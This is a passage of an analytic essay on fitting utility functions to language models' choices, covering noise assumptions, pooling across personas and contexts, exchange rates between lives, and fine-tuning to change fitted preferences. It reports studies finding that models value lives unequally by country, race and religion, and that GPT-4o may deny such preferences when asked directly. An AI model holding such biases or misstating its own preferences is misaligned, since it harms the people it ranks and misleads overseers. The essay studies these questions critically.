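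A minimalist can reply that the explanation was never meant to cover the exact gaps. If the aim is to explain which option the model usually picks, the Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry formulas agree that it is the one with the higher utility. Allowing the noise in two outcomes to be correlated doesn't change this, as long as the noise stays normal. Rice quotes a test from the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call an idealisation harmless if correcting it wouldn't change the predicted outcome much. By that standard, the choice between these forms of noise is harmless for the ranking but not for the gaps.

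The reply works only if the noise is symmetrical. Suppose outcome x has a utility of 1 nine times out of ten and −20 the tenth time, while y always has a utility of 0. The language model picks x 90% of the time, so a Thurstonian fit would rank x above y, even though x has the lower average utility (−1.1). The minimalist could avoid this error by defining the preferred outcome as the one the model usually picks, but then the outcome's utility would no longer explain why the model picks it.

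To avoid circular reasoning, the minimalist needs evidence of utilities other than the choices themselves, which is why the experiments on activations matter so much. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on fitted utilities, so the direction it found may depend slightly on the assumed form of the noise, but we can test whether pushing activations along that direction changes Gemma's choice without relying on any theory of noise.

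Rice's point about difference-makers also applies to the habit of answering "A". When two outcomes have nearly equal utilities, this habit may determine the answer, although the pooled fit leaves it out. Some minimalists, including Weisberg in his later work, accept models that omit less important causes. Rice replies that this doesn't help when a model distorts the important ones. For a utility fit, which causes are important depends on the pair. The habit can determine the choice between two similar kayaks, but it probably has little influence on a choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact. A minimalist could therefore limit the claim to outcomes that are far apart in utility, but it would then not cover the close choices, where a prediction would be most useful.

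## When do several partial utility models serve better than one?

Researchers who fit several utility functions to one language model have to show that several functions work better than one. They don't have to show that any of them captures the main cause of the model's choices, or expect one function to become accurate after enough corrections. The best-known argument for using several models comes from biology.

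### Generality, realism and precision

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, considered how to model many species that evolve, age and compete in a changing environment. He objected to putting all of this into one model with perhaps 100 equations and hundreds of parameters. He argued that biologists couldn't measure all the parameters, computers couldn't solve the equations, and the solutions would mean nothing to the people reading them. The philosopher Walmsley, in *The strategy of model building in climate science*, argues that such problems still affect the most advanced climate models.

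Suppose a researcher wants a complete utility fit, with separate utilities for every combination of 5 writing tasks, 10 personas, 7 languages and 2 answer formats, or 700 combinations in all. Mazeika and colleagues used about 179,000 replies for one fit, so 700 fits would need about 125 million. With 500 outcomes, the result would be 350,000 average utilities, too many for anyone to take in.

Simpler models have a different problem. Levins thought that they couldn't maximise generality, realism and precision all at once, so modellers have to give up one of the three:

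- Some give up generality. Many fishery biologists measure only what affects a particular species in the short term, and make precise predictions about that species. A utility fit for a single subject or a single chatbot is similar.
- Some give up realism. Physicists who moved into biology often used general equations that ignored time lags and the condition of individual animals. Mazeika and colleagues similarly cover a very wide range of outcomes and estimate exact numbers, but with a bare question that few users would ask.
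- Levins himself preferred to give up precision. His models predicted only which of two quantities would be larger, or whether a curve would rise or fall. A claim of this kind about a language model might be that it ranks a fall in poverty above a kayak in every context, with no figure for how much.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* gives up generality by covering only AI in teaching. Experts helped choose 48 principles, and each was turned into three scenarios: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that violates it. GPT-5.1 compared every pair of scenarios ten times. Only 0.22% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, and the fitted utility model matched 92.79% of GPT-5.1's majority choices. Both results are probably too favourable, because a third of the scenarios violate a principle by design, which makes many comparisons easy, and the 92.79% apparently covers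 the same comparisons used for the fit.

The narrow focus still helps, because a general list of outcomes would probably include too few about teaching to show that GPT-5.1 took consistent positions on contested questions. The experts agreed on 29 of the 48 principles, but on none of the four about emotions and the senses, whereas GPT-5.1 consistently favoured an emotionally responsive AI.

The fit gives GPT-5.1 one ranking for every classroom. The experts considered whether an AI should comfort a stressed learner itself or refer the learner to a person. Of those who answered, 47.1% said both approaches were important, depending on the context, a view that a single ranking of scenarios can't express.

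### Agreement between models with different distortions

Using several models can also show which results to trust. If models with different simplifications lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one of the simplifications. Levins called such a result a robust theorem.

For example, Levins used three models to conclude that species in unpredictable environments evolve to cope with a wider range of conditions. The first had two distinct habitats, the second had a continuous range of environments, and the third added simple genetics, which the other two ignored.

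He contrasted this with the claim that species with a higher growth rate have smaller populations on average. Biologists can derive the claim from a standard equation for population growth:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate and K is the number of animals the environment can support. But the result can reverse if predators kill a constant share p of the animals, which adds −px to the equation. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, a growth rate of 0.2 leads to 500 animals and a growth rate of 0.5 leads to 800. Levins concluded that biologists couldn't assert the original claim as fact.

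A ranking of outcomes would be robust in this sense if it appeared in fits with different contexts, answer formats and assumptions about noise. However, the distortions have to be independent. If the language model had to answer "A" or "B" in all five of a set of fits, their agreement can't show that the ranking would appear without the forced choice.

### What pooling can hide

Suppose a language model has two personas, one that chooses x over y 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. If a researcher pools equal numbers of answers from both, x wins 50% of the time. The Thurstonian model then gives x and y the same mean utility, so the language model looks indifferent between them, although neither persona is.

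Collecting more answers in the same proportions wouldn't help. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of personas. If 70% of the answers come from the first persona, x wins 66% of the time, and the language model seems to have a mild preference for x. To detect the problem, the researcher has to separate the answers by persona. A language model that was really indifferent would choose x about half the time under each one.

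Levins described a loss of information in biology similar to the one that makes a pooled figure of 50% ambiguous. Variation over time and patchiness in space can both make an environment uncertain for a species, but a biologist who knows only how uncertain it is can't tell which is responsible.

Pooling can also make orderly preferences look incoherent. Suppose a language model ranks three outcomes differently in each of three contexts, and always chooses according to the ranking for the context it is in.

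| Context | Ranking, best first | Chooses x over y | Chooses y over z | Chooses z over x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | x, y, z | Yes | Yes | No |
| School essay | y, z, x | No | Yes | Yes |
| Social media post | z, x, y | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of contexts | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Three rankings can each be transitive while their pooled choices favour x over y, y over z, and z over x, each by two to one. This is a version of the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. No Thurstonian fit can reproduce this cycle, but the three separate rankings would predict every choice correctly.

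A language model may have orderly preferences even when pooled data contain circular choices. A ranking based on answers to a single prompt may also fail to hold elsewhere, even if those answers contain no circles.

### How much preferences change with the task

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preferences depend on what it is writing. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a fifth condition, the models answered the question without a writing task. The models could reason at some length before choosing.

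Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy, in different contexts. They then compared each model's preferences on each trait between every pair of contexts. Preferences differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons (40% for subjective traits and 31% for objective ones). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least, so greater capability doesn't seem to make preferences more stable.

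When asked the question without any context, all five models favoured richer countries, the "Global North", more than they did on average across the contexts. With the video script, all five shifted towards the Global South. A utility model fitted to answers given without context may therefore be a poor guide even to a model's typical behaviour.

In the other experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted separate Thurstonian utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. The broad order of the outcome categories stayed much the same across contexts, but rankings within a category often changed. The broad order is therefore fairly robust in Levins's sense, although every context used a forced choice.

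These changes may not reflect a change in the model's values. A model may choose a more surprising answer for a Reddit post than for a school essay because it believes the post calls for one. This distinction matters for describing what the model values, but not for predicting what it will write.

Personas can produce even larger differences. When Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to each persona separately, the evil persona's utilities correlated negatively with those of several other personas.

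### How much preferences change with the format of the question

The wording and format of a question can also affect the answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In some versions they reversed the order of the answer options, and in others they asked for an option's number instead of its text.

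On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers varied across countries with a standard deviation of 0.114. The changes in format often shifted the models' answers by more than that. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because Khan and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and ran every question three times.

They also asked models to compare cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Telling a model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Asking it to give reasons first also significantly changed its ratings on three dimensions, though not exactly the same three.

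Khan and colleagues' most relevant experiment for utility fits tested how GPT-4o values lives in 11 countries. When GPT-4o had to favour one country in each pair, its choices produced a ranking of countries, as they had for Mazeika and colleagues. When Khan and colleagues added the option "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

Khan and colleagues conclude that a model largely constructs its stated preferences in response to the question format. That seems right about the ranking, but it may be equally true of the neutral answers. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, which wouldn't guarantee that it treats them equally when it has to choose. For example, a system that controls a single rescue helicopter has to decide where to send it, even if it has no preference.

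Two partial models may therefore be better than one here, one for situations where GPT-4o can decline to choose and one for situations where it can't. Neither would be GPT-4o's "real" valuation of lives. A model fitted only to forced choices would wrongly predict that GPT-4o favours some countries even when it is free not to. The experiment tested only GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer language models may behave differently.

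### Inconsistent estimates of what a person would pay

Companies may also want a language model to estimate how much a customer would value something. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function can reproduce such estimates, which concern a person's preferences rather than the model's own.

Each prompt briefly described a person's preferences, such as those of a traveller who cares mainly about a low fare. In some prompts, Ford and colleagues then asked for the most the person would pay for one item. In others, they listed prices for two items and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to like both offers equally.

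Suppose a language model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $450 for flight A and $600 for flight B. If A costs $300 and B costs $400, the traveller gains $150 from A and $200 from B, so B could cost another $50 before the two were equally attractive. But suppose the model, when asked to compare the flights directly, answers that B would have to be $20 cheaper. Its answers then conflict and lead to different recommendations, since the separate valuations favour B and the direct comparison favours A.

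Ford and colleagues ran this test on flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of a person for each. Six models answered 300 questions 15 times each. For each of the nine descriptions, Ford and colleagues looked for the utility function closest to the model's average answers. They let each item have any value and assumed only that a person's gain from an offer is the item's value minus its price.

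For five of the six models, no utility function could reproduce the average answers for any of the nine descriptions. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, showed significant inconsistency for four of the nine. In the table below, the columns for flights, apartments and hotels show the typical error of the best utility function as a percentage of the average price. The last two columns cover 48 comparisons between a model's separate valuations and its direct answer.

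| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Answers differ significantly | Answers favour opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
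| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The errors for flights and apartments are fairly small, and the two kinds of answer rarely favoured opposite offers. The errors for hotels are much larger, but there were only three kinds of hotel room, so each utility function had three adjustable values to account for 23 questions. For flights it had 19 values for 38 questions, which makes a close fit easier. The larger errors therefore don't show that models understand hotels less well.

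Direct comparisons should also add up. If B is worth $30 more than A, and C is worth $20 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. For Claude Opus 4.8, the sum of two steps differed significantly from the direct answer in 68.8% of cases. For Qwen, the figure was 6.2%, hardly more than the 5% expected by chance. In a small additional test, every model had larger average errors when a comparison was split into 8 or 16 steps than when it was split into two.

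Ford and colleagues conclude that a single utility function can't faithfully summarise these judgements. They advise developers to check a model's consistency before using its estimates and, where possible, to compare the estimates with those of real people. Their test assumes that a person's budget doesn't affect the dollar value they place on an item, which may be wrong for someone who can barely afford the rent. They also collected no human answers for comparison, and people's statements about what they would pay are known to be inconsistent too.

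A company could use one utility function to set prices and another to choose which of two offers to recommend. This might remove most of the inconsistency for Qwen, but it wouldn't be enough for Claude Opus 4.8, whose direct comparisons often conflict with each other. In either case, the company wouldn't know which function better represents the customer.

### Is a set of models too flexible to test?

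An obvious objection to using several fitted utility functions is that a large enough set can account for any choice. Suppose a researcher has five functions whose predictions are no better than independent coin flips. When a model chooses between two outcomes, the chance that at least one function predicts the choice correctly is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the researcher picks the function after seeing the choice, this success rate is no evidence that the functions can predict choices.

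Some philosophers also doubt that using several models is a kind of idealisation. Veit's *Model Pluralism* (2020) strongly supports the practice, but agrees with Angela Potochnik that multiple-model idealisation is a "dustbin category". Almost all science uses several models, so we learn little from the label about how any of them distorts its target. Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, also rejects the category, and argues that Weisberg misdescribes how climate scientists use sets of models, known as ensembles.

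These are mainly objections to Weisberg's classification, and a set of utility fits could be useful however it is classified. But the fits differ from an ensemble of weather models, which forecasters can sensibly average because every model predicts the same weather. Fits for two personas predict the choices of different characters, so averaging 90% and 10% gives the misleading 50% again.

It is also unclear whether several fits will always be needed. If a language model had only two personas, one larger fit could replace the separate fits, which would then be a Galilean shortcut. The case for multiple-model idealisation is stronger when there are too many contexts to list, or when people need a model simple enough to understand. Better computers would make answers easier to collect, but would not help people make sense of 350,000 utilities.

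A set of fits is testable if the researcher states in advance which fit applies where. Veit quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who makes a similar point about economics. Rodrik thinks economists make progress by building more models and getting better at working out which one suits each situation.

For a chatbot, the rule might be to use the news fit when the instructions ask for journalism, the Reddit fit when they ask for a social media post, and the bare-question fit otherwise. The rule can depend only on what the researcher knows before the chatbot chooses. The researcher then applies it to new conversations and compares its predictions with those of a single pooled fit. If the separate fits predict no better, or if every new conversation seems to need its own fit, the researcher should abandon them. Khan and colleagues recommend registering experiments in advance, which would also prevent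 researchers from changing the rule later.

Trhlik and colleagues expect other writing tasks, such as research papers and LinkedIn posts, to produce preferences close to those in their five contexts or in between. A researcher could test this by deciding in advance which of the five fits should apply to LinkedIn posts, then checking whether it predicts a model's choices better than the other four.

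A rule for choosing which utility model to apply will be harder to write for long conversations. A language model may start as an ordinary assistant and gradually adopt a character that nobody assigned to it, so the researcher would need a way to recognise the change before its next choice.

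## What do the sizes of fitted utilities and the exchange rates drawn from them mean?

Utility functions fitted in different contexts may rank outcomes in the same order but differ in how far apart in utility they place them. The best-known result in this field depends on these distances. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from the sizes of GPT-4o's fitted utilities that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

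### An order and a scale

If a fit only ranked three outcomes, utilities of 0, 2 and 4 would represent the ranking no better than 0, 8 and 64, although only the first set puts the middle outcome halfway between the other two.

The Thurstonian model selects among such sets of numbers using how often the language model picks each option, so its unit is the noise in the choices. When the variances of two outcomes sum to 1, a gap of 1 between their utilities means that the language model picks the higher-ranked outcome 84% of the time, a gap of 2 means 98%, and a gap of 3 means 99.9%. The gap therefore measures how reliably the language model picks one outcome over the other. Saying that it also measures how much better the language model considers that outcome is a further claim.

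Large gaps are also hard to measure directly. With twenty answers per pair, all of them favour the same outcome 63% of the time if the gap is 2 and 97% of the time if it is 3. The fit therefore estimates most large gaps by adding up smaller ones between intermediate outcomes.

### Lotteries as a second scale

Economists have another way of putting outcomes on a scale, which uses choices between lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if these choices meet certain conditions, they determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. For example, if someone is indifferent between getting the middle of three outcomes for certain and a 50–50 chance of the best or the worst, the middle outcome's utility is exactly halfway between the other two.

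This scale comes from attitudes to risk, whereas the Thurstonian scale comes from noise. The two need not agree, so agreement would be evidence that the sizes of fitted utilities mean something.

Mazeika and colleagues tested for such agreement by comparing the fitted utility of each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. Some lotteries stated the probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. Others left the model to work them out, such as "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which had roughly the average utility of the individual candidates. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller errors, with a correlation of −87.4% for stated probabilities and −67.6% for implicit ones.

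Rankings alone couldn't have produced this result. If three outcomes have utilities of 0, 8 and 64, a 50–50 lottery between the outcomes worth 0 and 64 should be worth 32, not 8. The sizes of the utilities therefore seem to carry some information, at least in the more capable models.

It is less clear how much the lottery results support the sizes of the fitted utilities. A model might rate every lottery as middling because a mixture of good and bad news sounds middling, and the average gap between a lottery's utility and the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities could then be fairly small. A useful benchmark would give every lottery the same utility and measure how much better the weighted averages predict the model's ratings. For the implicit lotteries, researchers also have to guess the model's probabilities, and a wrong guess can look like an error in its utilities or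 hide one. The lotteries that Mazeika and colleagues describe concern money and elections, so they don't show that the scale works for human lives.

### From utilities to an exchange rate

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that each consist of N units of some good, such as N people from Japan. They fitted a utility to each outcome separately, then drew a curve through the utilities for each good:

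U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of a single unit, and the slope a determines how fast utility rises with the number of units, N. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 × a to the utility. The first step doesn't force the utilities onto such a curve, so the close fit is a real regularity. However, the published exchange rates exclude every good whose fit had a mean squared error above 0.05.

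If the slope is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that match one Japanese life is:

N = exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

A gap of 1.15 between the two values of b gives an exchange rate of about 10 if the slope a is 0.5, and about 3.2 if a is 1. The unit of utility doesn't affect the rate, because doubling every utility doubles both the gap and the slope.

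In fact each good has its own slope, so no single exchange rate holds for all quantities. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for American lives and 0.6 for Japanese lives, and the gap is still 1.15. One Japanese life matches 10 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives match about 2,500, or 25 for each Japanese life. Starting from one American life instead of one Japanese life gives a rate of 6.8 rather than 10. Mazeika and colleagues combine the rates from the two directions into one figure, which hides any such difference.

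On this curve, a 50–50 gamble between saving 1 person and saving 100 has the same average utility as saving 10 for certain, whatever the values of a and b. A model that counted every life equally would prefer the gamble, which saves 50.5 people on average. Offering language models this choice would test whether the fitted scale for lives also describes how they handle risk.

An exchange rate can be estimated without a utility scale. GPT-4o consistently picked $10,000 over a car and a car over $1,000, so it values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000 on any utility scale. Mazeika and colleagues used a similar method to study patience. They offered models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of up to five years, and estimated the delayed amount at which the choices would split evenly. Researchers could do the same with lives by comparing one Japanese life with 2, 5, 10 and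 20 American lives.

A fitted curve lets researchers calculate exchange rates far outside the range of their questions. In an experiment on the wellbeing of named individuals, the plotted amounts run from 0.1 to 10 quality-adjusted life years, a hundredfold range, but the chart of exchange rates runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. A rate of 1,000 means that one amount is valued the same as another 1,000 times larger. No two of the plotted amounts differ by that much, so any rate that extreme requires extending the curve.

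### How a mild preference becomes a large rate

An exchange rate compares how much the country affects the model's choices with how much the number of people does. The preference between countries is the same throughout the table below, with the model picking the Japanese life 72% of the time when there is one life on each side. Only the slope differs, and the variances always sum to 1.

| Slope a | How often the model picks ten people over one from the same country | American lives per Japanese life |
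|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 316 |

A rate of ten to one can therefore come from a model that moderately favours one country and responds surprisingly weakly to numbers. If it did not respond to numbers at all, the rate would be infinite. A reader needs the slope as well as the rate to tell a strong bias between countries from a weak response to numbers.

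A small error in the gap can also produce a large error in the exchange rate. Overestimating the gap by 0.3 multiplies the rate by 1.8 if a is 0.5, and by 3.3 if a is 0.25.

Models' preferences sometimes do depend on the number of people affected. The rankings that Zhou and Ackerman used as incentives put the outcomes that saved the most people at the top, whatever those people's religion. This limits how far religion can outweigh numbers, but the bias could still be considerable.

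### The published rates and later tests

GPT-4o ranked lives by country in the order Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mazeika and colleagues also report that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They add that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, applied a similar method to models from 2025. It has not been peer reviewed, and the published excerpts cover race, sex, religion and immigration status but not countries. In its exchange rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a white life was worth one eighth of a black life and one eighteenth of a South Asian life. For GPT-5, lives in the other racial groups were worth almost the same as each other, but a white life was worth one twentieth as much. For Grok 4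 Fast, lives were worth roughly the same regardless of race or sex.

These results suggest that large rates aren't peculiar to GPT-4o. Models from several companies also showed bias in the same direction, which would be a strange coincidence if their answers were only noise. But Arctotherium's figures for immigrants raise a doubt about what the rates measure. GPT-5 valued "undocumented immigrants" about as highly as legal immigrants, but "illegal aliens" only about one eleventh as highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued undocumented immigrants the most of any category and illegal aliens the second least.

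In American usage, both terms refer to largely the same people. GPT-5's fitted utilities therefore value about eleven of these people under one term the same as one person under the other. The model may well be responding to the political outlook that a user signals by writing "illegal aliens", in which case part of the measured value reflects the wording rather than the people.

GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappeared when Khan and colleagues added a neutral option. Their forced-choice version doesn't confirm the figure of ten either, because they averaged GPT-4o's ratings of how strongly it preferred one country to another rather than measuring an exchange rate.

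A follow-up could keep the neutral option and vary the number of lives. If GPT-4o had no preference between one Japanese life and one American life but preferred ten lives to one, its rate would be close to 1. If it also declined to choose between ten lives and one, its answers wouldn't define a rate.

The original question asks which state of the world the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option die. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the one that is more surprising or implies more about the rest of the world. In informal re-runs that spelled out who would die, GPT-4o's exchange rates were much closer to 1.

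### Three ways to read "ten to one"

It is doubtful that GPT-4o's exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life is a Galilean idealisation, meaning an estimate that better methods will refine. If it were, the rate should stay near ten as researchers correct the fit, and GPT-4o should pick each option about half the time when asked to choose between ten American lives and one Japanese life. The effects of wording and of the neutral option cast doubt on this, although the order of the countries may hold up better than the number.

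The assumed shape of the noise also affects the exchange rate, because it changes the ratio between utility gaps. Suppose a model picks a Japanese life over an American one 73% of the time, and 100 people over one from the same country 99% of the time. The exchange rate is then 3.4 in a Thurstonian fit with equal variances and 2.7 in a Bradley–Terry fit.

Position bias distorts exchange rates less if it affects all goods alike. Pooling the two orders might shrink both the gap and the slope by 40%, from 1.15 and 0.5 to 0.69 and 0.3, and the rate would still be 10. The effects cancel only approximately, because the shrinkage depends on the size of the gap, and they don't cancel if the bias differs between goods. If it shrank only the slope for American lives, to 0.3, and left the gap at 1.15, one Japanese life would match 46 American lives instead of 10. Such differences are plausible, since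 Mazeika and colleagues found that models default to a favourite letter when they are nearly indifferent.

On a minimalist reading, GPT-4o contains something that assigns a value to lives and helps determine its choices. The close fit of the logarithmic curves is some evidence that the model responds to quantity in an orderly way, but it doesn't show what causes the response. To show that, researchers would need to find a quantity inside the model that is about the same for ten American lives as for one Japanese life. They would then have to show that changing this quantity shifts, by the predicted multiple, the number of lives at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. They would also have to show that the quantity depends on the people described rather than the label used for them. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders can't run this test on it, but they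 could try it on an open model, as Gilg and colleagues did for choices between tasks.

On the most modest reading, the exchange rate summarises one questionnaire. It means that, in this prompt and with no neutral option, replacing a Japanese life with an American one affects GPT-4o's answers about as much as dividing the number of lives by ten. Accurate predictions for new pairs in the same format are enough to support this reading, provided that they include pairs where GPT-4o chooses each option about equally often. To make the rate part of a multiple-model idealisation, researchers would also have to publish the rates for other wordings and answer formats, and state in advance which rate applies where.

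This reading fits the present evidence best. The bias could still harm people if a company built a system that asks a model for this kind of forced choice, for example to rank aid requests. The company would have to measure the size of the bias with the system's own prompts, since the figure of ten comes from a different questionnaire.

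## Does changing the fitted utilities change what the model does?

Suppose a company finds that its chatbot favours some countries over others. It could *fine-tune* the chatbot (train it further) on examples of unbiased answers until a new utility fit gives every country the same value. This would change the chatbot's answers to a questionnaire, but the company mainly wants to change how the chatbot would spend an aid budget.

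### Why control needs more than prediction

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward counts X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention has to affect Y only through X. A barometer's needle predicts storms but doesn't cause them, since nobody can prevent a storm by turning the needle. A fall in air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, but it isn't an intervention on the needle, because it affects the weather without going through the needle.

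The relation between X and Y only has to hold under some interventions. For example, pulling harder on a spring stretches it further until it breaks, so up to that point we can control its length by how hard we pull.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related point about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). One of his examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of unexpected inflation:

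unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose people have always expected 2% inflation, and unemployment has been 5% in years with 2% inflation and 4% in years with 4% inflation. Steady inflation of 6% would not permanently reduce unemployment to 3%, as an economist might infer from these data, because people would come to expect 6% and unemployment would return to 5%. The inference fails even though the data are accurate, because the new policy changes the expectations that produced them.

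Slama and colleagues found that a model's ranking of charities and other entities predicted its donation advice almost perfectly, but they didn't try to change the ranking. If fine-tuning changed the ranking, the new one might not predict the advice at all.

### Two structures behind the same fit

Imagine two chatbots that each choose charity X over charity Y 80% of the time, both in a questionnaire and when awarding a grant from a fund they manage. If the variances of the two charities' utilities sum to 1, the Thurstonian model gives X a mean utility 0.84 higher than Y's for both chatbots.

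One chatbot has a stored evaluation of each charity and uses it for both the questionnaire and the fund. The other has no such evaluation, but learned two unconnected habits from training data that included survey answers favouring X and, separately, examples of grants to X. The same fit describes both chatbots and predicts their grants equally well.

Now the company fine-tunes both on questionnaire answers until they choose X only 20% of the time, which changes the fitted gap to −0.84.

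| Chatbot | Chooses X in questionnaire, before and after | Gives X the grant, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One stored evaluation | 80%, then 20% | 80%, then 20% |
| Two separate habits | 80%, then 20% | 80%, then 80% |

The first row rests on the assumption that fine-tuning changes the stored evaluation. Fine-tuning might instead teach the chatbot to reverse its answer whenever a prompt looks like a questionnaire, which would leave the grants at 80%. Unchanged grants therefore don't prove that the chatbot has no stored evaluation.

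If a chatbot's grants change after it is fine-tuned on questionnaire answers, that doesn't prove that both depend on one evaluation. Fine-tuning can alter a huge number of weights, so it might change two separate habits at once. Researchers can partly check for this by giving a copy of the chatbot the same amount of training on unrelated answers. They can also train another copy on grants alone and see whether its questionnaire answers change, as they should if one evaluation underlies both.

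### Training a model on the votes of a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues tested utility control by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly normally brings together randomly selected members of the public to discuss an issue, but here a larger Llama model played the members.

For each question, the researchers drew six profiles from US census data, with details such as age, occupation, income and state, and randomly assigned each a political party. The prompt told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which treats the two parties differently. Each character then voted for one of two outcomes. The published procedure has no discussion stage, although discussion is a large part of a real assembly's purpose.

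Six votes are also a noisy measure of opinion. If 60% of the simulated population would choose A, six random voters produce a majority for A only 54% of the time, a tie 28% of the time, and a majority for B 18% of the time.

The training set contained 10,196 questions. If p is the share of votes for A, and P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the model gives to each answer, fine-tuning minimises:

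loss = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

If four of the six characters vote for A, this loss is lowest when the model chooses A two-thirds of the time. A second term penalises changes in the model's activations on ordinary instructions, to preserve its general abilities. This term may also make the new preferences less likely to spread to ordinary requests.

Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on 2,550 held-out questions, removing about two-thirds of the disagreement. But the training and held-out questions draw on the same 373 outcomes, and each outcome appears in about 55 training questions on average. The test therefore mostly shows that the model can apply its new ranking to new pairs of familiar outcomes.

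Mazeika and colleagues also claim that the change generalises to new scenarios. Their main evidence is a chart of political preferences, on which the model looks less biased after fine-tuning. But the chart is based on another questionnaire, in which the model had to choose between US policies.

Mazeika and colleagues come closest to testing other behaviour when they repeat their free-text questions, such as the one about saving a painting from a fire. The model named the option with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards. They conclude that the model still mostly uses its utilities as it did before.

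The overall score can't show whether changing the fitted utilities changes what the model does. If fine-tuning left the highest-ranked painting unchanged, for example, the model could give the same answer as before and still match its utilities. Questions where the highest-ranked option changed are more informative. If the model's free-text answers to those questions switched to the new highest-ranked option, the training would have affected more than the forced choices.

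### Setting a model's attitude to risk

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) aimed for an exact numerical target. They asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk).

For the seven open models, the researchers could read the scores that a model gives to "A" and "B" before it picks a letter. At a temperature of 1, the gap between these scores equals the utility gap in a Bradley–Terry model, so one query gives the exact probability of each choice. But the scores belong to two letters in one prompt, so they aren't a stored evaluation like the one in the chatbot example. Reading them doesn't show whether anything else the model does has the same source.

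Buchanan and Foster summarise a model's preferences with this utility function:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one towards a β of 0.0001, which would make it almost indifferent to risk, and the other towards 0.0045. They penalised differences between each copy's score gaps and the gaps that its target utilities implied.

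Suppose the safer portfolio has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, while the riskier one has 12% and 40%. The fitted parameters imply the following choices.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Estimated β | Chance of choosing the safer portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0091 | 57% |
| Target of 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 2% |
| Target of 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 79% |

The version in the last row is less risk-averse than the original but picks the safer portfolio more often, because fine-tuning also made its choices much more decisive. A given utility gap now affects the scores about 19 times as much.

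The estimates miss their targets by 13% and 1.3%. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own figures the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates, which is outside those intervals. The misses are too small to matter for most choices.

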